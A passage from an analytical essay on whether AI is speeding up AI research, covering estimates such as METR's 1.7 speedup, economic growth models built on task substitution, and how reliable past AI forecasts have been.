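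Lines of code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies a substantial gain. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all of his economic models imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

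Suppose coding has a third of the weight in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same. If she produces eight times as much useful code, her productivity doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). But if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as many lines gives her only four times as much useful code, and her productivity rises by a factor of about 1.6.

### Automation levels and OpenAI's research intern

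Anthropic also measures the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, and no one outside the company has published a check of them.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the rest would still take 74% of the time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because some of the work that AI leads may be less urgent. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end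 of that year. A straight line through the two figures adds 25 percentage points every six months and reaches 100% slightly later, in early 2028. Both extrapolations assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

In September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. Its next target is an AI researcher by March 2028. A system could reach the intern milestone and still speed up the company very little, for instance if checking its results took as long as doing the work. OpenAI's claim can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts a share of its work while OpenAI describes what a system can do.

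### How AI Futures got from METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study that AI-attributable acceleration had reached 1.7, which matches the calculation with 2/1.2. The table repeats that calculation for other paces METR considered possible, and for a case in which AI accounts for only half of the increase.

| Current pace (historical pace = 1) | AI causes 80% of the increase | AI causes 50% of the increase |
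|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 |

Someone could accept everything METR wrote and still defend a figure as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.1. The forecasters stress that speeding up all AI progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With the weights in the first example, researchers would have to be about 14 times as productive, or 6 times if labour has half the weight. If those weights are roughly right, then either the staff polls that METR distrusted are more accurate than they seem, or AI is helping in some other way, or AI accounts for less than 80% of the acceleration.

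The figure of 1.7 was a surprise to the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November 2026. They now estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in six ways:

| Method | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Continues the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI is good enough at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
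| Staff productivity | Extends employees' self-reported gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much of the research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Gain per index point | Extends the rate at which each point on the Epoch index adds more to research productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software alone can produce an explosion, and predicts superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
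| Filtered simulation | Keeps only the runs of their earlier model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates span about 16 months, a narrow range for six methods, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several start from METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's own ratings or polls, so one mistake about Anthropic could move most of the dates together. Some of the dates may also be too late, because the first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation.

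The straight-line method's result depends on how far away the goal was to begin with. The method puts the goal eight to ten months after the forecast, which equals 16 to 20 months of progress at the old pace if progress is now about twice as fast. A reader who thinks a superhuman AI researcher was six years away at the old pace can accept METR's estimate and still expect one in late 2029.

The filtered simulation gives the earliest date and deserves the most caution. Fewer than 4% of runs of the most aggressive version had such a large speedup by November, and those are the runs in which AI improves fastest. If the real speedup is 1.3, the filter has kept the wrong runs. Lifland and colleagues get a later date when they also require a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because the acceleration then has to be more gradual than in most of the runs kept by the original filter.

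Someone who trusted the old model would start with a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7, or odds of 1 to 24. If METR was five times as likely to publish these findings with such a speedup as without it, the odds become 5 to 24, or a 17% chance. The findings would have to be 24 times as likely for the chance to reach 50%, and METR's own range makes a factor that large hard to justify. The forecasters could instead conclude that the model was wrong from the start. They looked for the fault in its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

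Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a slowdown was a real possibility in late 2026. In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, though Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. The forecasters themselves call for a pause.

### One-off jumps and a weak loop

A single unusually good model can look like an acceleration. Anthropic calculated in the spring that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on the index, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. That put the model about five months ahead of that trend. If nothing else changed, the company would make 17 months of progress in that year and seem to be moving 1.4 times as fast, then return to its old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only 1 point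 above the old trend.

Mythos Preview may have been a larger model that used more computing power than the trend predicted. Todd thought at the time that AI probably wasn't helping researchers enough to explain the jump. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from newer unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and METR found that they made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. METR was also confident that training compute hadn't grown faster, which further weakens the explanation. But the three models come from one company over four months, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

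AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented that technique. A similar invention at Anthropic could have raised its scores in 2026, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the increase came from such an invention or from AI's help with research.

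Others had expected roughly what METR found. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that so many people, including METR's team, had not expected this result. He mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the limits of the data but still considers the main finding significant. He notes that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for the open-ended work that a superhuman AI researcher would have to do.

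Naam argued the opposite in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026, before METR's study. He thought the feedback loop was too weak to produce an explosion and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's study weakens the part of his case that rests on public models, because a reader who looks only at those models can reasonably see one jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress. It weakens his argument about the feedback loop much less. AI could make progress 1.7 times as fast and then hold it at that pace, if each further improvement added too little to research to keep the pace rising. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues found the loop weaker than it would need to be to keep the pace rising, for models up to Claude Opus 4.8.

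A lasting speedup would bring every date forward, even if the feedback loop is weak. If progress stays at twice its old pace, an event that was 4 years away at the old pace arrives in 2, and one that was 40 years away arrives in 20. The second event is still decades away, and only a pace that keeps rising would bring it within a few years.

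## Separate AI capability from economic transformation

An AI company could double the pace of its research without any visible effect on world output. Published estimates of AI's effect on output range from a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues think the estimates differ so much mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The low estimates are based only on the abilities of recent models, so they are poor evidence about what would happen after AGI arrived.

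Some economists expect very capable AI but still predict ordinary growth. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists expected AI to advance well beyond the systems then available by 2030, but they expected US output, productivity and labour force participation to stay close to their historical trends. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to "weak links", economists' term for bottlenecks in production.

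### What free software would be worth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. In their model, many tasks combine to produce output, and *σ* is now the elasticity of substitution between those tasks. If *σ* is below 1, total output stays finite even when some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out an extreme case. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

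(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

When *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1 / (1 − *s*). The same formula applies to research in which AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest.

| Share of GDP that AI makes free | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (roughly half of all labour) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
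| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If *σ* is 1 or more, every entry in the table is infinite, because people could use more and more of whatever AI had made free and do without the rest. The result therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which economists don't know well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and cites estimates both below and above 1. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by only 19%, which implies a *σ* of about 0.2. At a *σ* of 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

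The share *s* is a share of spending, not of the number of tasks. An AI might be able to do half the tasks people do at work, but if those are the cheap ones, *s* could be 10%. Computing shows how small the economic effect of a large technical advance can be. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer gives us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet were introduced.

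Making AI better at the tasks it already does soon adds little to output. With *σ* at 0.5 and half of GDP affected, a tenfold improvement multiplies output by 1.82, a hundredfold improvement by 1.98 and an infinite one by 2. Extending the infinite improvement to 60% of GDP would raise the multiple to 2.5. So an AI that can do more kinds of work matters more for the economy than one that is far better at mathematics. Jones and Tonetti find the same in US history, estimating that productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks.

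That estimate needs some caution because the figure for how fast machines took over tasks came from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement the paper calls "heroic". If the true rate was half that, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The formula also leaves out a source of growth, because "nothing else changes" means that the people and machines AI replaces stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would be 1 / (1 − *σ*). With *σ* at 0.5, freeing half of GDP would then quadruple output instead of doubling it, and free software would add 4% instead of 2%. The real effect would fall somewhere in between, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. The table's figures are therefore closer to a lower limit than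 to a best guess.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

How much a doubling of output raises annual growth depends on how long the doubling takes. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, and AI doubles output relative to that trend over ten years, growth averages 9% a year. If the doubling takes 30 years, growth averages 4.4%. Growth would reach 30% a year only if the whole doubling happened in under three years, and it would then drop back to 2% unless AI took over more tasks.

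A forecast of explosive growth therefore needs to say how fast AI spreads to new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti model this with a loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it in two ways:

- **AI continues past patterns.** Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.
- **The whole economy behaves like the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

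These are illustrations from a preliminary paper, and the numbers are still changing. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti gave 19% instead of 13% for 2060. A Princeton summary of their work (2026) describes explosive growth "with a 75-year delay". The computer-industry version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its economy has already sped up before the forecast begins.

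In the slower version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or always leave some to people. If that model is right, we can't tell from today's growth figures whether growth will eventually explode.

Bottlenecks don't guarantee slow growth, though. Korinek and colleagues, in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company, consider three scenarios up to 2030:

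| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, even though *σ* is 0.5 and robots don't improve quickly. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI, because the work that AI can't do now limits output. The team attaches no probabilities to these scenarios. Its model also can't produce a singularity, since it covers only the years to 2030 and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model is useful mainly for showing that rapid automation of cognitive work alone could raise growth to half the 30% threshold.

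### When output can buy more workers

The case for explosive growth starts from what happens when machines can do nearly all the work, including physical work. Today a firm that buys a second tractor for the same driver gains little. If the tractor drives itself, the second one adds as much as the first. Labour becomes something the economy can build, and growth then follows a simple rule:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear

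Jones and Tonetti start their model with an economy that invests 20% of its output, has $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Under full automation, multiplying the share invested by the output per dollar of capital and subtracting wear gives yearly growth of 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3%. So full automation isn't enough for explosive growth if machines cost as much relative to their output as today's capital. But if a machine produces output worth its own cost in a year, an economy that invests 35% of its output grows by 30% a year. If computers and robots wear out by 20% a year instead of 5%, the economy would have to invest half its output to grow that fast.

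Machines that get cheaper or more productive each year raise growth even if the share of output invested stays the same. Tom Davidson's 2021 report combined this effect with the feedback loop that drove earlier accelerations in growth, in which more output leads to more research, which raises output further. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but didn't think anyone could be highly confident of it. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investment in chips determines how much work AI can take over, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

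On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu compares the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. On this view, most of AI's economic value comes from doing huge numbers of ordinary jobs, and only a small part comes from brilliant AI scientists. A superhuman AI researcher in one laboratory would then be early evidence of an economic explosion rather than its start.

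The most important objection is that some work may always need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and comforting a patient with dementia through a bad night. Suppose such work makes up 5% of GDP and AI makes the other 95% free. By the formula, output rises 3.6-fold if *σ* is 0.3 and 20-fold if *σ* is 0.5. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

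A permanent bottleneck would rule out a mathematical singularity, but not a period of explosive growth. An economy growing 30% a year takes five years to grow 3.6-fold and more than eleven to grow 20-fold. The bottleneck objection works better as an argument about timing, because if the last few tasks take decades to automate, growth never reaches 30% a year during that time.

Land, minerals and energy could also limit growth once labour no longer does. AI can't create more land, as Conversable Economist notes, though better technology can get more out of each acre. Governments may forbid or delay some uses of AI, and customers may prefer a human teacher. These constraints don't show when explosive growth would happen, but they make it less likely to follow from capable AI, and later if it does.

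Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. They disagree about when machines will be able to do the work. The economic model can't settle that question because it bases its pace of automation on the past.

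### Slow adoption and small estimates

Even after AI can do a kind of work, people may go on doing it as before for years. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes three stages: inventing an AI method, building products on it, and changing how organizations work. Each stage takes longer than the one before, and the last depends on contracts, training, liability and habit. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

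Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had adapted to them.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that firms may need to adapt less to AI than they did to electricity. An existing firm wouldn't need a redesign to use a system that can join video calls, read the company's files and learn the job like a new employee. New firms could also start without human staff and undercut the old ones. This reply depends on reliability that AI hadn't shown on real work in 2026, and it doesn't address licences or liability. Their argument seems strong for AI that only assists people, but it is much weaker for AI that could replace a remote worker outright.

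Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) turns slow adoption into a number. The calculation takes a few lines:

1. About 20% of the work in the US economy consists of tasks that AI can affect.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. This leaves 4.6% of all work.
3. AI cuts the cost of that work by about 14%.
4. Productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14%, or roughly 0.65%, over the whole decade.

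That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The multiplication is sound for small changes, so any criticism has to be about the inputs. They are based on AI much like the models of 2023, which help with some office tasks, and they leave out new products and faster science. If AI could affect 50% of the work, firms used it for 80% of that, and it halved the cost, the same calculation would give 20%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu, questioning some of his choices. According to Jones and Tonetti, they used the same kind of reasoning and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure.

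*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) gives a later estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Arnon thinks AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, twice Acemoglu's share, but still finds that it raises output by a total of only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The 2035 figure is easy to confuse with an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would raise output by 16% in ten years.

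These estimates are good evidence against the narrow claim that tools like those of 2024 will transform the economy as they spread. They don't contradict a near-term forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, because they don't estimate what such a system would do.

### Looking for the transformation in economic data

William Nordhaus proposed a more general check in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If machines were close to taking over production, productivity should already be growing faster each decade, income should be shifting from workers to the owners of capital, and computers and software should make up a rising share of all capital. Nordhaus found that productivity wasn't accelerating and that most of his tests failed. A few trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century or more away.

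We can repeat one of the tests with the figures Jones and Tonetti use for the US private sector. Capital's share of income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. At the pace of the last 23 years, it would reach 100% in about 150 years. But a straight line through data from before AI did much work can't detect a sudden change. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, which would be unmistakable. Almost all of the difference between their three scenarios appears after 2027, however, so statistics that show little change in 2026 would fit all three. The test could also miss faster growth, because in Jones and Tonetti's main case growth speeds up while capital's share hardly moves.

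Interest rates should respond earlier, since they depend on what people expect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone. If investors expected either, they would lend only at high rates. Long-term interest rates after inflation were low, so the three concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about 30 years.

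How much can rates rule out? Suppose a bond's repayment would be worth nothing to its owner if AI transformed the world before the bond came due. An investor who gives that a 50% chance would pay half as much for the bond:

| Chance of transformation before the bond comes due | Extra yearly return on a 10-year bond | Extra yearly return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
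| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits, because even a very rich bondholder would have some use for the money. In mid-2025 the real return on 30-year US government bonds was about 2.5%, roughly a point higher than when the three wrote. If AI were the only reason for the rise, it would imply about a one-in-four chance of transformation within 30 years, but heavy government borrowing could explain all of it. The evidence against a widespread belief in transformation within ten years is much stronger, because such a belief would add seven points to the return, which would be impossible to miss. This is evidence only of what investors believe, and they may not have thought about the question carefully.

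AI use is spreading among firms, but from a low starting point. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure and means that newer results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or one clerk uses it to draft letters.

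Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier 0.7%. Building data centres counts as output whether or not the AI inside them proves useful, so part of any rise in growth would come from construction rather than from the use of AI.

AI has advanced furthest in software, and a bottleneck is already visible there. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The formula for *σ* = 0.5 fits these figures if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it, and getting other people to agree. By the same formula, even instant and free coding would raise releases by only 56%. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the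 top of their range and a release today may contain more than one did before. It still suggests that a large gain in one skill leads to a much smaller gain in finished products, even in the industry where AI should be easiest to use.

AI research could accelerate while effects of this kind hold back everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy needs. They add that a feedback loop can strongly improve narrow capabilities while doing little for broad ones.

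### The lag in a forecaster's own dates

Forecasters sometimes give separate dates for AI capability and economic growth, which lets us measure the delay they expect between them. In April 2025, Erdil predicted the full automation of remote work around 2045. Earlier that year, in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation with Barnett, he estimated that it would take 30 to 40 years, preferably 35, for growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. The range from 30 years to his preferred 35 corresponds to roughly 2055 to 2060.

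These dates imply a lag of 10 to 15 years, but Erdil gave them on different occasions. In the conversation itself, he put AI that can do any remote job about 30 years away, which leaves a lag of only five years. Most of the apparent delay arises because he moved the capability date forward between the two occasions. A short lag also fits the gradual acceleration he expects, because much of the economic change would happen before AI could do every remote job.

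Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, gave a median of 10 to 15 years for AI capable of producing growth of 30%, and 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself. That looks like a lag of five to ten years. But he was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would lead to such growth at all. Doubt of this kind moves a median even if there is no delay:

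1. Say he is 75% sure. The chance of explosive growth reaches 50% only when the chance of the capability reaches 67%, because 0.75 × 67% = 50%.
2. With a constant hazard rate and a median of 12.5 years for the capability, the chance of the capability reaches 67% after about 20 years.

Barnett's two dates are therefore consistent with growth exploding as soon as the AI exists, or not exploding at all. Reading the gap between them as the time companies need to adopt AI misinterprets him.

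The same reasoning applies to near-term forecasts. Suppose AI that can do all white-collar work arrives at the end of 2027. With Erdil's five-year lag, growth passes 5% a year around the end of 2032, and with a 15-year lag, it does so around the end of 2042. Growth of 30% by 2030 would require a much shorter lag, cheap robots, willing governments and enough electricity. A forecaster who expects it has to multiply in the probability of each.

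## Weigh the records of short-run and long-run forecasters

Nobody can grade Erdil's or Barnett's dates yet, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Critics of near-term forecasts often quote the failures. Some of these quotations are less reliable than they look, so it helps to check what each forecaster said before grading the forecast.

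### Dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, which makes it due in 1980. Simon was wrong about what machines could do by then. In the same passage, he expected people to keep working in the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services. His 1957 chess prediction is easier to grade. He said a computer would be world champion within 10 years, and it took 40.

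The best-known quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder, may not be his. In a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quotes him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach describes watching the robot search several rooms for a block, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the team never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky's own writing is a fairer test of his forecasting. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That forecast was also wrong, but by much less than the one in Life.

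I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion both kinds of forecaster still use, gave a series of dates that Muehlhauser collected:

| When Good wrote | His date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | Before 2001, more likely than not | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |

All four forecasts were too early. He sometimes forecast a "really useful artificial brain" and sometimes an ultraintelligent machine, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but his central date moved 15 years later in the 11 years from 1959 to 1970.

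Other researchers were more cautious than Simon, though their forecasts are much less famous. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second, on most definitions, by 2022, so the most cautious group did best. Even near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, almost three-quarters of those surveyed gave dates more than 20 years away.

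Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves about four years. He was right that it wouldn't come before 2005. He gave no probability, so if 2030 passes without it, we won't be able to say exactly how wrong he was.

### The cluster around 20 years

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 dated predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert, for a combined 36% of the 95.

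Only 12 of 55 predictions placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death, which contradicts a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their lives.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used to identify experts almost certainly recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. "Expert authority" in that column seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition, or a non-expert relying on experts. Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others.

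Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remains among AGI researchers and futurists but is much weaker among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version, has only 65 predictions, because the original counted some people several times and treated a few surveys as individuals. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and one set of interviews from 2011–2012. Many of these forecasters had probably influenced each other.

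According to AI Impacts, people who made predictions before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. If they had been tracking real progress towards a fixed date, the later predictions should have given a shorter wait. This is good evidence that most of these people had no reliable way to measure how far away AI was, though it does little to show when AI will arrive.

Suppose somebody says "20 years away" every year from 1960 to 2040, and human-level AI then arrives in 2040. Of the 81 forecasts, 60 are too early, one is exactly right and 20 are too late. Only the 11 made between 2015 and 2025 are within five years of the truth. The correct forecast is made in 2020, after decades of failed ones, and the forecast made in 2039 is 19 years too late. So a long run of failures is a reason to ignore this person's forecasts, but not to expect AI later than they predict.

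The same caution applies to the 15 predictions in the original database that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found that these resembled the rest and took this as a sign that the rest might share their errors. But if most people say "about 20 years" in every decade, predictions that fail and predictions that succeed will look the same at the time.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead in other fields

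Poor forecasts of AI could mean that nobody can forecast anything decades ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by grading forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997. In both years, specialists and generalists estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible border changes or secessions.

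They graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Specialists | Generalists | Error added by each further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

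Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened. On nuclear weapons they even beat a rule that assigned every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that when one country became a nuclear power within 25 years and another didn't, specialists had given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. It suggests that the questions may have been fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

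These results show that forecasts 25 years ahead can have value, but they give little support to any date for a singularity. The forecasters had a list of countries to compare, several of which already had weapons programmes. They could score well by knowing that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a bomb, without knowing the year. Someone who predicts a singularity has only one event to consider and has to get the year roughly right. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 (four of them specialists) and 34 in 1997, and only three countries changed status.

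In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for larger records of long-range forecasts and found hardly any that he could learn from. His review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, contrasts forecasts that can be graded with forecasts that are too vague to grade. A 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was about 4% too high. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" can't be graded, because it is unclear whether a chess computer, for example, would count.

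Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether a wrong forecast was a confident prediction or a long shot. Often there is also no simple rule to compare them with, such as extending the previous trend. The people who ran the most prominent studies apparently never went back to check the forecasts, so their forecasters had little reason to try hard. Cold Takes searched widely for systematic answers and still found it hard to judge the record of past futurists. So we don't have a general success rate for forecasts made 20 or more years ahead, and anyone who quotes one is probably relying on a few memorable cases.

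### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The recent record is much better documented, and it shows forecasters underestimating AI progress, the opposite of Simon's error. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened by October 2026. Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

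| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
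| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical panelist missed by even more. He finds that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

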